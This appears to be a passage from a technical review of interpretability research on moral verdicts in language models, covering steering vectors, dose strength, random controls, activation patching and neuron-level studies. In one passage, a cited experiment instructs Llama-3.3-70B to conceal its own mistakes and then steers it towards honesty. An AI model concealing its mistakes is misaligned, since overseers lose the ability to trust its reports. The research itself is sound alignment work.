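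Probes also depended on probability mass. Yu, Li and colleagues trained some probes on pairs of wrong answers to science questions, with the more probable answer as the target. The training data included no answers labelled as correct, yet in Qwen2.5-7B these probes picked the correct answer out of four on 78% of new questions. Choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token was right on only 50%.

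This result may not apply to moral verdicts, because the steering test covered only one small base model and questions with an official correct answer, which many dilemmas lack. The vector also came only from questions where the correct answer had more mass, so its construction could not separate correctness from mass. Balancing the set with questions where the wrong answer had more mass might not fix this. Vectors built from those questions pointed almost the opposite way in a two-dimensional projection, so averaging the two kinds might cancel most of the vector.

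The risk that a moral vector changes only the answer words depends on how researchers build it. The risk is high when they contrast the answers a model favours with those it rejects, and lower for the foundation vectors of Yu and colleagues, which come from scenes that contain no question.

Two moral steering results don't fit the hypothesis that the vector strengthens a model's existing preferences. In Shi's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B leaned strongly towards "unacceptable", so strengthening that preference should have made it stricter on most items, but in the main results the positive dose made it more lenient on average. The other result is a single decision, La Cava and Tagarelli's queue example, in which Gemma 2 2B initially preferred to hold the place for 15 minutes but became almost certain to choose 30 when the vector was added. Reporting steering effects separately for dilemmas where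 the model already prefers the moral option and those where it doesn't would show how common such cases are.

### Choosing between "A" and "B"

The same objection applies to the view that verdicts come from a general evaluation of good and bad. Liga and colleagues used one direction to shift moral verdicts, verdicts about other norms and descriptive verdicts, but that direction may only make favourable words more likely.

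They partly tested whether their attention heads affect the moral concept or only the answer words by showing the better and worse versions of a pair as "Option A" and "Option B", ending the prompt with "I choose Option", and measuring the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Neither the instruction nor the answer contained a word of praise or blame. The models chose the better version for a median of 90% of the pairs.

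| Heads removed | Preference lost, moral pairs | Preference lost, other norms | Loss when asked which option contains a given word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten located heads | 24% | 21% | 6–7% |
| Ten random heads | 5% | 7% | 5–6% |

The median drop in performance from removing the heads was several times larger than the drop from removing random heads. If the heads only promoted words like "good", the two drops should have been about the same. The last column shows that the larger drop did not occur simply because the model needed these heads to read two options and name a letter.

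But the result varies greatly between models. Ablating the located heads reduced the preference more than ablating any random set in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for other norms, and in two tuned models the preference grew. Six is still more than expected by chance. With 20 random sets, as in the main ablations, ten arbitrary heads would beat every random set about once in 21 attempts, or in fewer than one model out of 14. The located heads also beat every random set in three models when the task was to find a word, so part of their advantage may come from a general role in handling options.

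In some models, the heads therefore do more than choose evaluative words, though in others they may not. The test doesn't show whether the shared steering direction changes more than the answer words, because removing a head's whole output is a different intervention from adding one vector.

### Vectors that carry the answer format

A vector might also contain information about the format of the prompts it came from. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this with seven relations between words, such as antonyms, synonyms and plurals. None of these relations is moral, but the method applies to any concept.

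The researchers gave four Llama and Qwen models a few examples of a relation and then asked them to complete it for a new word. The examples came in one of three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, or multiple-choice questions. For each relation and format, they computed a function vector by summing the outputs of the attention heads that did most to produce the right answer when patched.

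Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for different relations were very similar when they came from the same type of prompt, with an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama-3.1-70B.

One steering test used a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, Llama-3.1-70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Steering with the antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised this by 56 percentage points. Steering with the antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, because the answers in those prompts were letters in brackets.

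Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. Vectors taken from these heads on open-ended English prompts raised "sweet" by 49 points, and those taken on multiple-choice prompts raised it by 35. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, with no overlap among the top five in any of the four models.

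The more abstract vectors had smaller effects overall, and almost none when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they could strengthen a relation that was already present but hardly introduce one. If moral concepts work similarly, choosing the vector with the largest effect on "Yes" and "No" may favor vectors that encode the question's format over vectors that encode the moral concept.

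Some moral vectors still have an effect when the format changes. For example, the foundation vectors of Yu and colleagues come from short scenes but change questionnaire ratings.

### Four tests that separate the explanations

Reversing the wording of the question is the most direct test. A researcher asks whether an act is acceptable and then whether it is wrong, and records how steering changes the "Yes" minus "No" gap each time. Two averages separate the effects:

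word effect = (change for "acceptable" + change for "wrong") / 2

judgment effect = (change for "acceptable" − change for "wrong") / 2

In the diary example, the answer-word vector changes both gaps by 3, which gives a word effect of 3 and a judgment effect of 0. The moral vector changes them by 3 and −3, which gives a word effect of 0 and a judgment effect of 3. A mixed vector, (1, 0.5), changes them by 3 and 1, so two thirds of its effect on the first question comes from the answer word. The test only works if the unsteered model answers the two questions consistently, since a model that misreads "wrong" would appear to show a word effect.

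The equivalent test for a questionnaire is to reverse the numbering of the scale. Andersen and Dichas did this without steering, and it changed the answers of even the two models that passed the attention check with both numberings. Gemma 4's squared distance from the average Norwegian profile fell from 5.42 to 2.80, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 8.98 to 4.42. They did not repeat their activation steering with the scale reversed.

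Averaging results over both option orders removes any preference for a letter or position. Suppose steering raises "A" by 2 logits whatever it stands for, and raises the approving option by 1. The gap in favour of approval changes by 3 when approval is option A and by −1 when it is option B. The average is 1, which is the effect on approval alone. Yu, Li and colleagues prove that averaging logits over balanced orders cancels the effect of position exactly, provided that this effect doesn't depend on the option's content.

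A steering vector can still change the model's answers by acting on the wording of the options rather than the moral concept. In the hostage dilemma that Sauter and Schirmer use, the options are "I refuse to kill the leader" and "I kill the leader". A vector that made the model avoid the word "refuse" would increase rule-breaking whichever option came first. Rewording the refusal as "I let the leader live" would check for this.

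Researchers need two kinds of non-moral questions with the same answer words. Factual questions, like the one about Lyon, test whether steering pushes the model towards "Yes" in general. Questions about manners or craftsmanship test whether steering changes a general sense of good and bad, a change that would not affect the answer about Lyon. For both kinds, researchers should compare logit gaps as well as answers.

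Free text avoids fixed answer words, but it should be scored by people or models that aren't told which vector produced it. If the model gives its verdict first, a vector that directly changes only the verdict word can indirectly change the reasons that follow. Asking for the reasons before the verdict reduces this problem.

### How published steering results fare

| Study | Closest test | Result |
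|---|---|---|
| La Cava and Tagarelli | Swapped options | Passed, with rotated answer letters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Non-moral questions | Passed a lenient version with three number puzzles |
| Hu and colleagues | Free text | Passed for good against bad conduct |
| Xu and Sun | Free text | Failed, since rival theories' vectors had the same effect |
| Liga and colleagues, shared direction | Non-moral evaluations | Failed as a test of moral content, since all verdicts moved |
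| Yuan and colleagues | Swapped options | Not swapped in their A/B question |
| Andersen and Dichas | Reversed scale | Run only without steering |
| Shi | None of the four | Verdict measured only with fixed words |

Hu and colleagues have the best evidence that steering changes more than the answer words. Their model continued neutral openings that didn't call for an answer like "Yes" or "acceptable", so the vector must have changed what the model wrote about. But we can't tell from free text alone whether the vector was specifically moral.

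La Cava and Tagarelli's result can't come from a preference for a particular answer letter. It could partly come from a preference for larger amounts, because in their examples the most moral option is also the largest (all of the €30, or the full 30 minutes). But their vector also partly worked on Moral Stories, where the choice is between following and breaking a norm, which suggests that a preference for larger amounts isn't the whole explanation.

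Xu and Sun set a harder test, because their scoring gave no credit for following rules in general or for reaching the verdict the theory supports. A vector that changed only the answer words would score nothing for that change. Their vectors failed, which shows that a test of reasons can be much stricter than a test of verdicts.

The questionnaire results of Yu and colleagues could reflect a change in the moral concept or only a push towards particular digits. MMLU answers are letters, so the models' steady scores on it can't rule out a push towards digits. On the question about political views, 7 means "very conservative", so a push towards higher digits could help explain why few models moved in the liberal direction.

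Shi's result is the most open to the objection that steering changes only the answer words, because it depends entirely on words that always mean approval or disapproval. Shi had set aside 220 legal items, 160 of them about contracts, but did not use them in the reported results. Testing the contract items with the same answer words could have shown whether the framing direction also makes the model answer "Yes" to questions about what a contract means.

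## How strong an intervention can be before its result stops counting

A steering vector can point towards the right concept and still give a misleading result if it is too long. Real text produces only certain combinations of the numbers in a model's internal state, and training has adjusted the later layers to respond sensibly to those combinations. A long vector can push the state to a combination that the model never reaches by itself. A neuron that no real prompt activates may then fire and change the verdict, as in the two-number model with a threshold of 3.

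### The perturbation ratio

The dose alone is hard to interpret because states are much larger in some models than in others. The perturbation ratio corrects for this by dividing the length of the added vector by the average length of the state at that layer.

*Rule vs. Consequence* used doses of 40 to 60 in Qwen2.5-7B, where the average state has a length of about 430, so the doses were about 9% to 14% of that length. In Llama-3.1-8B, a dose of 2 was the same percentage of the average length as a dose of 60 in Qwen, which implies an average length of about 14.

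The difference between Qwen's large states and Llama's small ones more likely comes from the models themselves than from 4-bit compression, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. Shi attributes Qwen's large states to this compression, but Shi compressed Llama in the same way. The ratio is 0.14 under either explanation.

| Study | Largest ratio in the main experiment | Tokens that received the vector |
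|---|---|---|
| Shi | 0.14 | Last token of the prompt |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.20 | Last token of the prompt |
| La Cava and Tagarelli | 0.10 | Every token of the prompt |
| Xu and Sun | 0.20 in Llama, 0.11 in OLMo, 0.05 in Qwen | Last token of the prompt and every generated token |

Interventions with similar ratios can disturb a model by different amounts. A ratio of 0.10 at every token may disturb a model more than 0.20 at one token, because later attention heads read from all the changed tokens. Yu and colleagues found little loss on MMLU up to the 0.20 ratio in the questionnaire experiments, but that was the largest they tried, so their results don't show where damage begins.

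### A small ratio can still produce an unusual state

The ratio compares the vector's length with that of the whole state, much of which may be the same for every prompt. Suppose states have a length of 100, and the states for kind and cruel acts differ by 2. A vector of length 10 has a ratio of 0.10, but it is five times the natural difference. If the states differed by 30 instead, the same vector would be a third of the natural difference.

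A second measure of strength is therefore the vector's natural length, which is the size of the average difference that produced it. By this measure, the main doses in Xu and Sun were mild, at no more than half the natural length, even though their highest ratio in Llama exceeded any of Shi's.

If the evaluative direction of Liga and colleagues affects a model as a real difference between phrases does, applying it at one natural length should produce about 100% of the gap between a pair's two versions. Typical effects were reasonably close, at 70 to 150%, but the largest was 240%, which suggests that the vector affected some models more strongly than real phrases do.

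Shi looked for unusual states by checking each of the 3,584 numbers in Qwen's state separately. After steering at a dose of 60, 94.2% of them were within three standard deviations of their usual average. Shi takes this to confirm that the state stayed within its normal range, but about 208 numbers were more than three standard deviations away. Without steering, only about 10 would be that far away if the numbers followed a normal distribution. Real activations can have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so judging the result requires the same percentage for unsteered states, which Shi doesn't give.

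Checking each number separately also misses unusual combinations. If two numbers each range from −3 to 3 but are nearly equal in every real state, the state (2, −2) passes both checks even though no prompt produces it.

### Why a very large vector drowns out the prompt

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove what happens as the strength of an added vector grows without limit. A transformer rescales its final state to a standard size before computing the next word, so once the added vector is much longer than the rest of the state, the rescaled state consists almost entirely of that vector.

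Suppose two questions lead to the states (−1, 2) and (1, −2), which point in opposite directions. Adding 10 times the vector (1, 0) and rescaling to length 1 gives about (0.98, 0.22) and (0.98, −0.18). Adding 100 times the vector gives about (1.00, 0.02) and (1.00, −0.02), so the model can barely distinguish the questions. Later layers can't correct this because they also rescale their input, which keeps their contributions within fixed bounds however large the added vector is.

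In the limit, the scores of all words depend only on the vector:

logits → output matrix × rescaled v

The gap between "Yes" and "No" is then the same for every question. The model would give the same verdict on comforting a crying child as on mocking one. If it answered "Yes" when asked whether an act is acceptable, it would also answer "Yes" when asked whether the act is wrong.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts. At a strength of 200, the most probable next words included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly" under the "evil" vector, and "thieves" and "truth" under the "lying" vector. The latter words fit the topic of lying, but a model that produces them isn't necessarily lying. A very strong intervention may therefore show what topic a vector relates to without showing that the vector controls the behaviour it is named after.

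Smaller doses can also mislead. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as the dose increases. Only the words that the vector favours most keep rising. Here is an invented case in which each unit of the vector adds 1 to the logit of "acceptable" and 2 to that of "virtuous":

| Dose | P("unacceptable") | P("acceptable") | P("virtuous") | Logit gap, "acceptable" minus "unacceptable" |
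|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | −1 |
| 3 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 12% | 88% | 5 |

Tracking only the probability of "acceptable" would suggest that the strongest dose made the model stricter, when the model had only switched to a more approving word. The logit gap avoids this mistake because competition from other words cancels out. Shi used a measure of this kind and still found that the effect stopped growing steadily above a dose of 60. Competition can't explain that, so the later layers had probably begun to respond differently.

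General damage starts at the smallest doses but grows slowly at first. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured it by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model finds real text more surprising. Near zero, the increase is proportional to the square of the dose:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ c × dose²

Doubling the strength of a weak intervention roughly doubles its effect on the logit gap but quadruples the damage. At very high strengths, the damage levels off because the output no longer depends on the text.

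### Repeated, broken and contradictory answers

The same mathematics explains why models repeat themselves when the added vector is too strong. If the next word depends only on the vector, and the experiment adds the same vector at every step, the same word ranks highest every time. Xu and Sun saw this when they added the difference between an instructed and a neutral prompt at every layer at once. Every response, in all three models, consisted of repeated words up to the length limit. Each layer passes on what earlier layers received, so the additions accumulate. If each had a length of 1 and they all pointed the same way, the state would carry 20 extra units by layer 20.

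An intervention that is only somewhat too strong leaves the text readable but worse. When Xu and Sun added moral-theory vectors at three layers, the Kantian vector lowered coherence and factual accuracy by up to half a point (on a scale from 0 to 1) in OLMo and Llama. In some experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, punctuation marks became the most probable next tokens and the output degenerated.

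Moral answers can also stop depending on the question while remaining well formed. That would explain why the Norwegian loyalty vector flattened all five foundation scores in the Qwen3 models. In other cases, the answers can contradict the model's reasoning, as they did under strong steering in *Persona Vectors in Games*.

Experiments that measure only the probabilities of fixed answer words can miss all of this. An easy way to check is to have the steered model write a few sentences at each steering strength.

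### Random directions of the same length

To measure how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone, researchers add random vectors of the same length. In a 3,584-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/60. If verdicts depended linearly on the state, a random vector would typically have about 1/60 of the effect of the most effective vector of its length.

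Shi's two random vectors had about 40% of the effect of the framing direction. If steering affects verdicts linearly, the framing direction is only about 4% as effective as the best possible direction. Otherwise, a disturbance of this size has nonlinear effects on verdicts. Either way, much of the change in verdicts that steering causes requires no moral information.

The number of random vectors matters too. A direction that is no better than random will beat both of two random vectors a third of the time, and will beat all five that Liga and colleagues used a sixth of the time. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 random vectors.

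The axis that separates Xu and Sun's two theory vectors shows why a random-direction control matters. At its natural length, the axis did no better than a random direction. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like weak but real steering towards Kant. The axis outperformed the random direction only at higher strengths, so a stronger intervention can be more informative than a weak one, provided the text stays coherent.

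A random control is fair only if it disturbs the model as much as the intervention it is compared with. When Liga and colleagues removed the SAE features that distinguished moral from neutral prompts, the gap in Llama-3.1-8B fell by 0.27 more on moral pairs than when they removed random features. But in this autoencoder and several others, removing the moral features took 1.5 to 2.2 times as much out of the model's state as removing the random ones. Liga and colleagues warn against reading much into the sizes of these effects.

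A random vector may also be too weak a control, since most random directions may have little effect on the model. For their Jacobian-lens experiments, Liga and colleagues built ten control directions from random pairs of vocabulary words, using the same procedure as for the moral direction. The model uses such directions to choose words, so if the moral direction has a larger effect than they do, that effect is harder to dismiss as a reaction to any meaningful change.

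### Measuring and limiting side effects

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from steering in several ways. They told Llama-3.3-70B to conceal its own mistakes and steered it towards honesty. A language model scored the fluency, structure and grammar of each response from 0 to 100. They also measured how unlikely the steered text was under the unsteered model, how often responses reused sentences or four-word sequences from earlier turns, and how much steering lowered scores on general benchmarks. They considered only settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence.

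No single measure is enough. A fluency score will miss a well-written answer that condemns an act and then recommends it. Repetitive text may be highly predictable to the unsteered model, so a score based on predictability can miss it. For moral verdicts, someone also has to check whether the reasons support the conclusion.

Herbster and colleagues also tested two methods that change a token's state only if its projection onto the honesty direction falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. One method moves the projection to a typical honest value, and the other reflects it across the boundary. The table shows an invented case in which the boundary is at 0, honest responses average 2 and dishonest ones average −2.

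| Position before steering | Fixed vector (+4) | Move to the honest average | Reflect across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed vector pushes the third token, which was already honest, far beyond the usual range. In the experiments, all three methods made the model much more honest, but the fixed vector caused more repetition in long conversations and damaged general abilities more. Moving tokens to a typical value also suits causal tests, since it sets the property to a level that the model reaches by itself. But the rest of the state stays as it was, so the combination may still be unusual.

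Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define damage inside the model. If steering moves a state from h to x, then

collateral damage = average of (f · (x − h))² over the other feature directions f

They estimate this quantity from the directions that the model's states use most on ordinary text, because nobody can list all the features. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Their method keeps the state's length constant and looks for the least damaging change that reaches a chosen alignment with the target direction. When steering was equally successful, the model's accuracy was up to 20% better with this method than with a fixed vector.

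An intervention with low collateral damage can still produce an abnormal state. Suppose that ordinary states vary around zero by about 10 along one axis and by about 1 along another. A shift of 2 along the first axis is small compared with the usual variation, but its estimated damage is 10² × 2² = 400. The same shift along the second axis is twice the usual variation, but its estimated damage is only 4. The method therefore selects the second shift, which protects heavily used features but moves the state further from its normal range. This choice makes more sense for controlling a model than for learning how it normally works.

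### What a dose-response curve has to show

A smooth dose-response curve isn't enough to make a result count. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the share of responses showing a concept mostly follows an S-shape as the dose rises, so almost any vector that favours the measured words should produce a smooth curve. They recommend finding the dose at which the model breaks down, then choosing the most effective dose below it that keeps quality acceptable. Shi likewise used the largest dose at which effects still grew steadily. These rules work well for controlling a model, but they select doses near the edge of its working range, where the evidence about ordinary use is weakest.

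To count as evidence that a moral representation drives a model's verdicts, an effect should already appear at doses up to the natural length, and adding the vector should have the opposite effect to subtracting it. The effect should be comparable in size to that of changing the text, and larger than the effects of random vectors and of a vector for a related property at the same doses. Researchers should choose the dose on one set of dilemmas and measure the result on another. Three of the settings Xu and Sun tried raised the target theory's score by about 0.09 to 0.10 on the four dilemmas used for development, then lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07 on new ones.

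The verdict should also continue to depend on the case. Two invented vectors show why an average can't establish this:

| Perturbation ratio | Vector A: kind act | Vector A: cruel act | Vector B: kind act | Vector B: cruel act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −6 | 6 | −6 |
| 0.1 | 8 | −4 | 6 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | −2 | 5 | 3 |

Both vectors raise the average approval gap by 2 and then by 4 logits. Under vector A, the model becomes more lenient but still separates the two acts by 12 logits. Under vector B, the separation shrinks from 12 to 8 to 2, and the model eventually approves of both acts. A researcher who reported only the averages would count the two vectors as equally good evidence, although vector B mostly erases the difference that a moral verdict is supposed to reflect.

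## Where in the network a moral verdict takes shape

A 32-layer model reading a 12-token prompt produces 384 states, one per token after each layer, and any of them could contain information about a moral judgment. Researchers patch these states one at a time to find which ones affect the judgment.

### Patching one layer and one token at a time

Take two prompts that differ in one word, "Comforting a crying child at the playground is" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground is". Patching each state in turn from the first prompt into the second, and recording how much of the difference in verdict it recovers, gives a map like this one, with invented figures:

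| State copied | Layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 18 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited word ("Comforting") | 98% | 45% | 5% | 0% |
| Last word of the phrase ("playground") | 0% | 30% | 25% | 1% |
| Last token ("is") | 0% | 5% | 55% | 98% |

The two ends of the map are the same for any model. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only at the edited word, so patching that word recovers the full effect of the edit. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the last token alone, so patching that token does the same. The experiment can therefore only show which tokens carry the effect in between, and at which layers.

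A recovery of 55% at layer 18 means that the last token's state at that layer holds enough information to produce about half of the difference. Layer 18 or any earlier layer could have computed that information, because the state is a running total of everything the layers have added so far. The state may not hold a verdict yet, since an attention head could have copied the word "mocking" there for later layers to process.

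### The word "morally" delays the verdict

Liga and colleagues patched the last token layer by layer in their 14 models and recorded the depth at which the patch first recovered half of the gap between the better and worse versions of a phrase. A depth of 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end.

| | Prompt ends in "is" | Prompt ends in "is morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Median depth at half recovery | 0.53 | 0.67 |
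| Range across models | 0.39–0.63 | 0.48–0.80 |
| Models with the same layer for moral and other norms | 11 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

In a 32-layer model, these medians correspond to about layers 17 and 21. With "morally" in the prompt, the two kinds of norm reached half recovery within one layer of each other in six of the remaining seven models. The depth therefore depends on the prompt and hardly at all on whether the phrase concerns cruelty or bad manners. This is consistent with a single evaluation shared by both kinds of norm, although Liga and colleagues note that a separate moral computation could run at the same layers.

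The cause of the delay is unclear. The last token is "is" in one prompt and "morally" in the other, so the two depths were measured at different tokens. Any extra word might cause the same delay, and repeating the measurement with "is socially" would test this.

The edited words recover half of the gap only up to a depth of 0.21 to 0.27. Between there and the middle of the network, neither the edited words nor the last token recovers half, so other tokens probably carry much of the difference. An approximate trace of the inputs to the ten heads that Liga and colleagues located supports this. About 30 to 40% of the signal comes from the edited words, 23 to 28% from the rest of the phrase after them, and 21 to 30% from "is" or "is morally".

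Patching can also produce high recovery where no moral judgment happens. Copying the output of the first layer's neurons at every token recovers 70 to 80% of the gap, because that output identifies the edited word. Later layers must still compute that mocking a child is worse than comforting one.

### What the located heads read and write

An attention head divides its attention among the tokens up to the current one. Liga and colleagues compared the ten located heads with the average head, measuring attention from the last token:

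| Attention to | Located heads | Average head |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 28% | 15% |
| Edited words, with "morally" in the prompt | 4% | 2% |
| "is", without "morally" | 19% | 8% |
| Edited words, without "morally" | 9% | 4% |

The average head places about half of its attention on the first token of the prompt, while the located heads place about a quarter there. Moral phrases and phrases about other norms receive shares of attention within two percentage points of each other.

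These heads contribute little to the answer directly. The final state is the sum of the components' outputs, so researchers can split the difference in score between the favourable and unfavourable answer words into each component's contribution. The heads contributed 2.2% of it with "morally" in the prompt and 1.4% without, while neurons contributed nearly three quarters. But removing the heads' output reduced the moral gap by about a fifth, so they must act mainly through later components.

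Much of the heads' effect also arises before the last token, so an experiment restricted to that token would have missed most of it. When Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' output with its average at the last token only, the moral gap shrank by 7%, about a third of the reduction when they replaced it throughout the prompt.

### Why the most readable layer may not be the one that acts

Suppose layer 5 writes a harm label into the state, and a head in layer 12 reads it and lowers the verdict. The label stays in the state, so a probe can still find it at layer 25, perhaps more easily than at layer 5 because other information has faded. But changing the label at layer 25 does not affect the verdict, because the only head that uses it has already run.

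*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* looked for both kinds of layer in models that write four steps of moral reasoning. Its probes predicted how another language model scored the mixture of five ethical theories in each step. They worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B.

The distance between those two peaks may overstate how much the models differ, because many other layers did almost as well. In Llama, the probe's error was 0.1234 at layer 63 and 0.1241 at layer 50, compared with 0.159 for a guess based on the step number alone. 26 Llama layers and 14 Qwen layers came within 0.005 of the best result. Probe training also failed at 23 late Qwen layers, so Qwen's early peak is only the best of the layers where training worked.

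The estimated effect of steering was largest at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen. To estimate this, the researchers took one vector from the best probe layer, added it to stored states at 14 layers, and read each result with the probe for that layer. They never ran the rest of the model on the changed states, and they make no causal claim from these figures. When they steered the models during text generation, they used only layers 63 and 17, so they didn't test whether an earlier layer would have worked better.

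Finding the layer that encodes a moral verdict doesn't guarantee that intervening there will have a large effect either. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra trained a two-layer transformer to predict people's choices in trolley-style dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the second layer, 45 neurons encoded which group the model's own moral weights favoured, with 95% accuracy. Removing these neurons lowered the model's agreement with those weights from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always guessing the more common answer would have given 77.7%, so the removal reduced the model's advantage over guessing by less than a tenth. This model is not a language model, but a large language model can also encode moral information that it barely uses.

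### Experiments on single neurons

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, argue that a few neurons late in the network can control a verdict. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 284 pairs of prompts, such as lying to save lives and lying to save face. They first added a vector at the last token in ten layers spread through the network. At the best strength, this moved the verdict clearly in the expected direction for 20% of the pairs.

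They then pushed only the neurons that differed most between the two prompts, in layer 28 and layer 31, which is the last layer when counting from 0. Pushing one neuron per layer produced what they call a flip in 89% of pairs, and pushing five per layer produced one in every pair.

A flip here is a shift of more than 0.039 in the logit margin. If we count only the two answers, that is enough to raise the probability of "acceptable" from 50% to 51%, so most flips may have left the model's preferred answer unchanged. The threshold was half the ten-layer test's, and by the paper's formulas the push on ten neurons was several times as long as the vector added to each layer in that test.

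Liga and Yu also chose the direction of each push by trial, reversing it if the verdict moved the wrong way. Almost any neuron with a measurable effect could pass such a test. They didn't compare their chosen neurons with random ones or test single neurons in earlier layers. The experiment shows that late neurons can shift the answer, which is unsurprising so close to the output, but it doesn't show that the verdict forms in the late layers.

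Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits*, searched more widely, using 240 pairs of moral and immoral statements about the five moral foundations and liberty. They found the largest numbers of specialised neurons for care and sanctity, and fewer for fairness and loyalty. In their account of preliminary results, *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, they counted a neuron as specialised if it was more active on the same side, moral or immoral, in at least 55 to 60% of pairs and the average difference exceeded a small threshold.

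The consistency filter is lenient. If each foundation has 40 pairs, a neuron that responds at random will favour the moral statement in at least 60% of them about 13% of the time. Among many thousands of neurons, a large number could pass by chance, although the second filter would remove some of these.

Schacht and Lanquillon then set the chosen neurons to zero while the model wrote its responses. Without the care neurons, some models wrote less empathetically and more neutrally. In a few experiments, grammar also got worse, and some sanctity neurons overlapped with punctuation patterns. A probe trained to tell moral text from neutral text scored the responses. A lower score therefore means that a response contained less moral content, which can happen without any change in the model's moral judgments.

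*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* describes which neurons are active but does not intervene on them. About 5% of the neurons it lists have an ethics label, whatever the type of prompt, but the first such neuron typically ranks third in trolley problems and ninth in other dilemmas and role-play. These rankings don't show whether the model's verdict depends on ethics-labelled neurons, because a neuron ranked ninth could affect the verdict more than one ranked third. The paper leaves that question to intervention studies.

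### Comparing the reported layers

Researchers can also locate a moral tendency by patching states between two versions of a model. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for the Knobe effect, the tendency to call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one. The finetuned Llama-3.1-8B rated harmful side effects 1.60 points more intentional than helpful ones on a scale from 0 to 10. Replacing its state after a single layer with the base model's state reduced this difference to zero.

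Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a small set of middle-to-late layers, where the states for harmful and helpful cases differ most. But replacing the whole state after layer 11 discards everything the tuned model did up to that point, leaving the first part of the base model joined to the last part of the tuned one. Patching near the end would probably remove the bias too, because hardly any of the tuned model would be left. Locating the bias would require finding the earliest layer at which patching removes it, and also patching in reverse, from the tuned model into the base one.

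The next table compares the depths from these studies.

| Study | Model | What the depth refers to | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liga and colleagues | 14 models | Last token recovers half the gap, no "morally" | 0.53 |
| Liga and colleagues | 14 models | The same, with "morally" | 0.67 |
| Liga and colleagues | 8 models up to 3B | Moral standard easiest to read with a Jacobian lens | 0.6–0.9 |
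| Raimondi and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Gemma, 7–9B | Central layers where base-model states remove most of the bias | 0.3–0.5 |
| Liga and Yu | Llama-3-8B | Only layers where they tested single neurons | 0.9–1.0 |
| *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories* | Llama-3.3-70B | Ethical theory easiest to read | 0.78 |
| *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories* | Qwen2.5-72B | Ethical theory easiest to read | 0.21 |

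Only the shift from 0.53 to 0.67 clearly comes from the prompt, because the models, phrases and measure stayed the same. The 14 models ranged from 0.39 to 0.63 under the prompt without "morally", which is the best evidence of differences between models. The contrast between 0.78 and 0.21 is unreliable evidence of such differences because of the flat peaks and failed probes.

Most of the other differences could come from what each method measures. The Jacobian lens measures which standard applies, whereas patching measures which version of the phrase the model prefers. Liga and Yu's figure is high because of where they chose to look. Even results at a similar depth may concern different things, so the framing pathway that Konrad and colleagues traced through layers 20 to 25 of Gemma-3-4B may not be the stage where the models studied by Liga and colleagues reach half of the gap.

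### When the model reasons before it answers

These patching experiments mostly concern answers the model gives immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, the verdict can also develop from one sentence to the next, because each sentence becomes input for those that follow. The model might settle on a verdict while reading the case and then write a defence of it, or it might reach the verdict through the reasoning.

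A researcher could stop the model after each sentence of its reasoning, ask for an immediate answer and record the logit gap. If the gap was 5 before the first sentence and 6 at the end, the verdict was mostly settled before the reasoning began. The reasoning could still matter, for instance by maintaining the verdict. To test that, the researcher would replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite conclusion and see whether the verdict changed to match. Patching the last prompt token isn't enough, since Xu and Sun found that it could reproduce an instruction's effect on the next word without reproducing the reasoning.

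Studies of written moral reasoning give only indirect evidence about where in the network a verdict forms. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that models favour duties when they reason before answering, but shift towards consequences when they explain an answer afterwards. The later explanation is therefore not a simple report of the earlier reasoning. The earlier reasoning may not have produced the verdict either, because a model could write duty-based arguments for a conclusion it had already reached.

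*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories* varied what six OpenAI models wrote before they judged 100 scenarios. Their average accuracy was 60.8% when they reasoned in four steps and could draw on any ethical theory. It fell to 53.4% when they had to use a single theory, about the same as without the steps. The written reasoning may have caused the difference, but the instructions also changed and could have altered the verdict before the model wrote anything.

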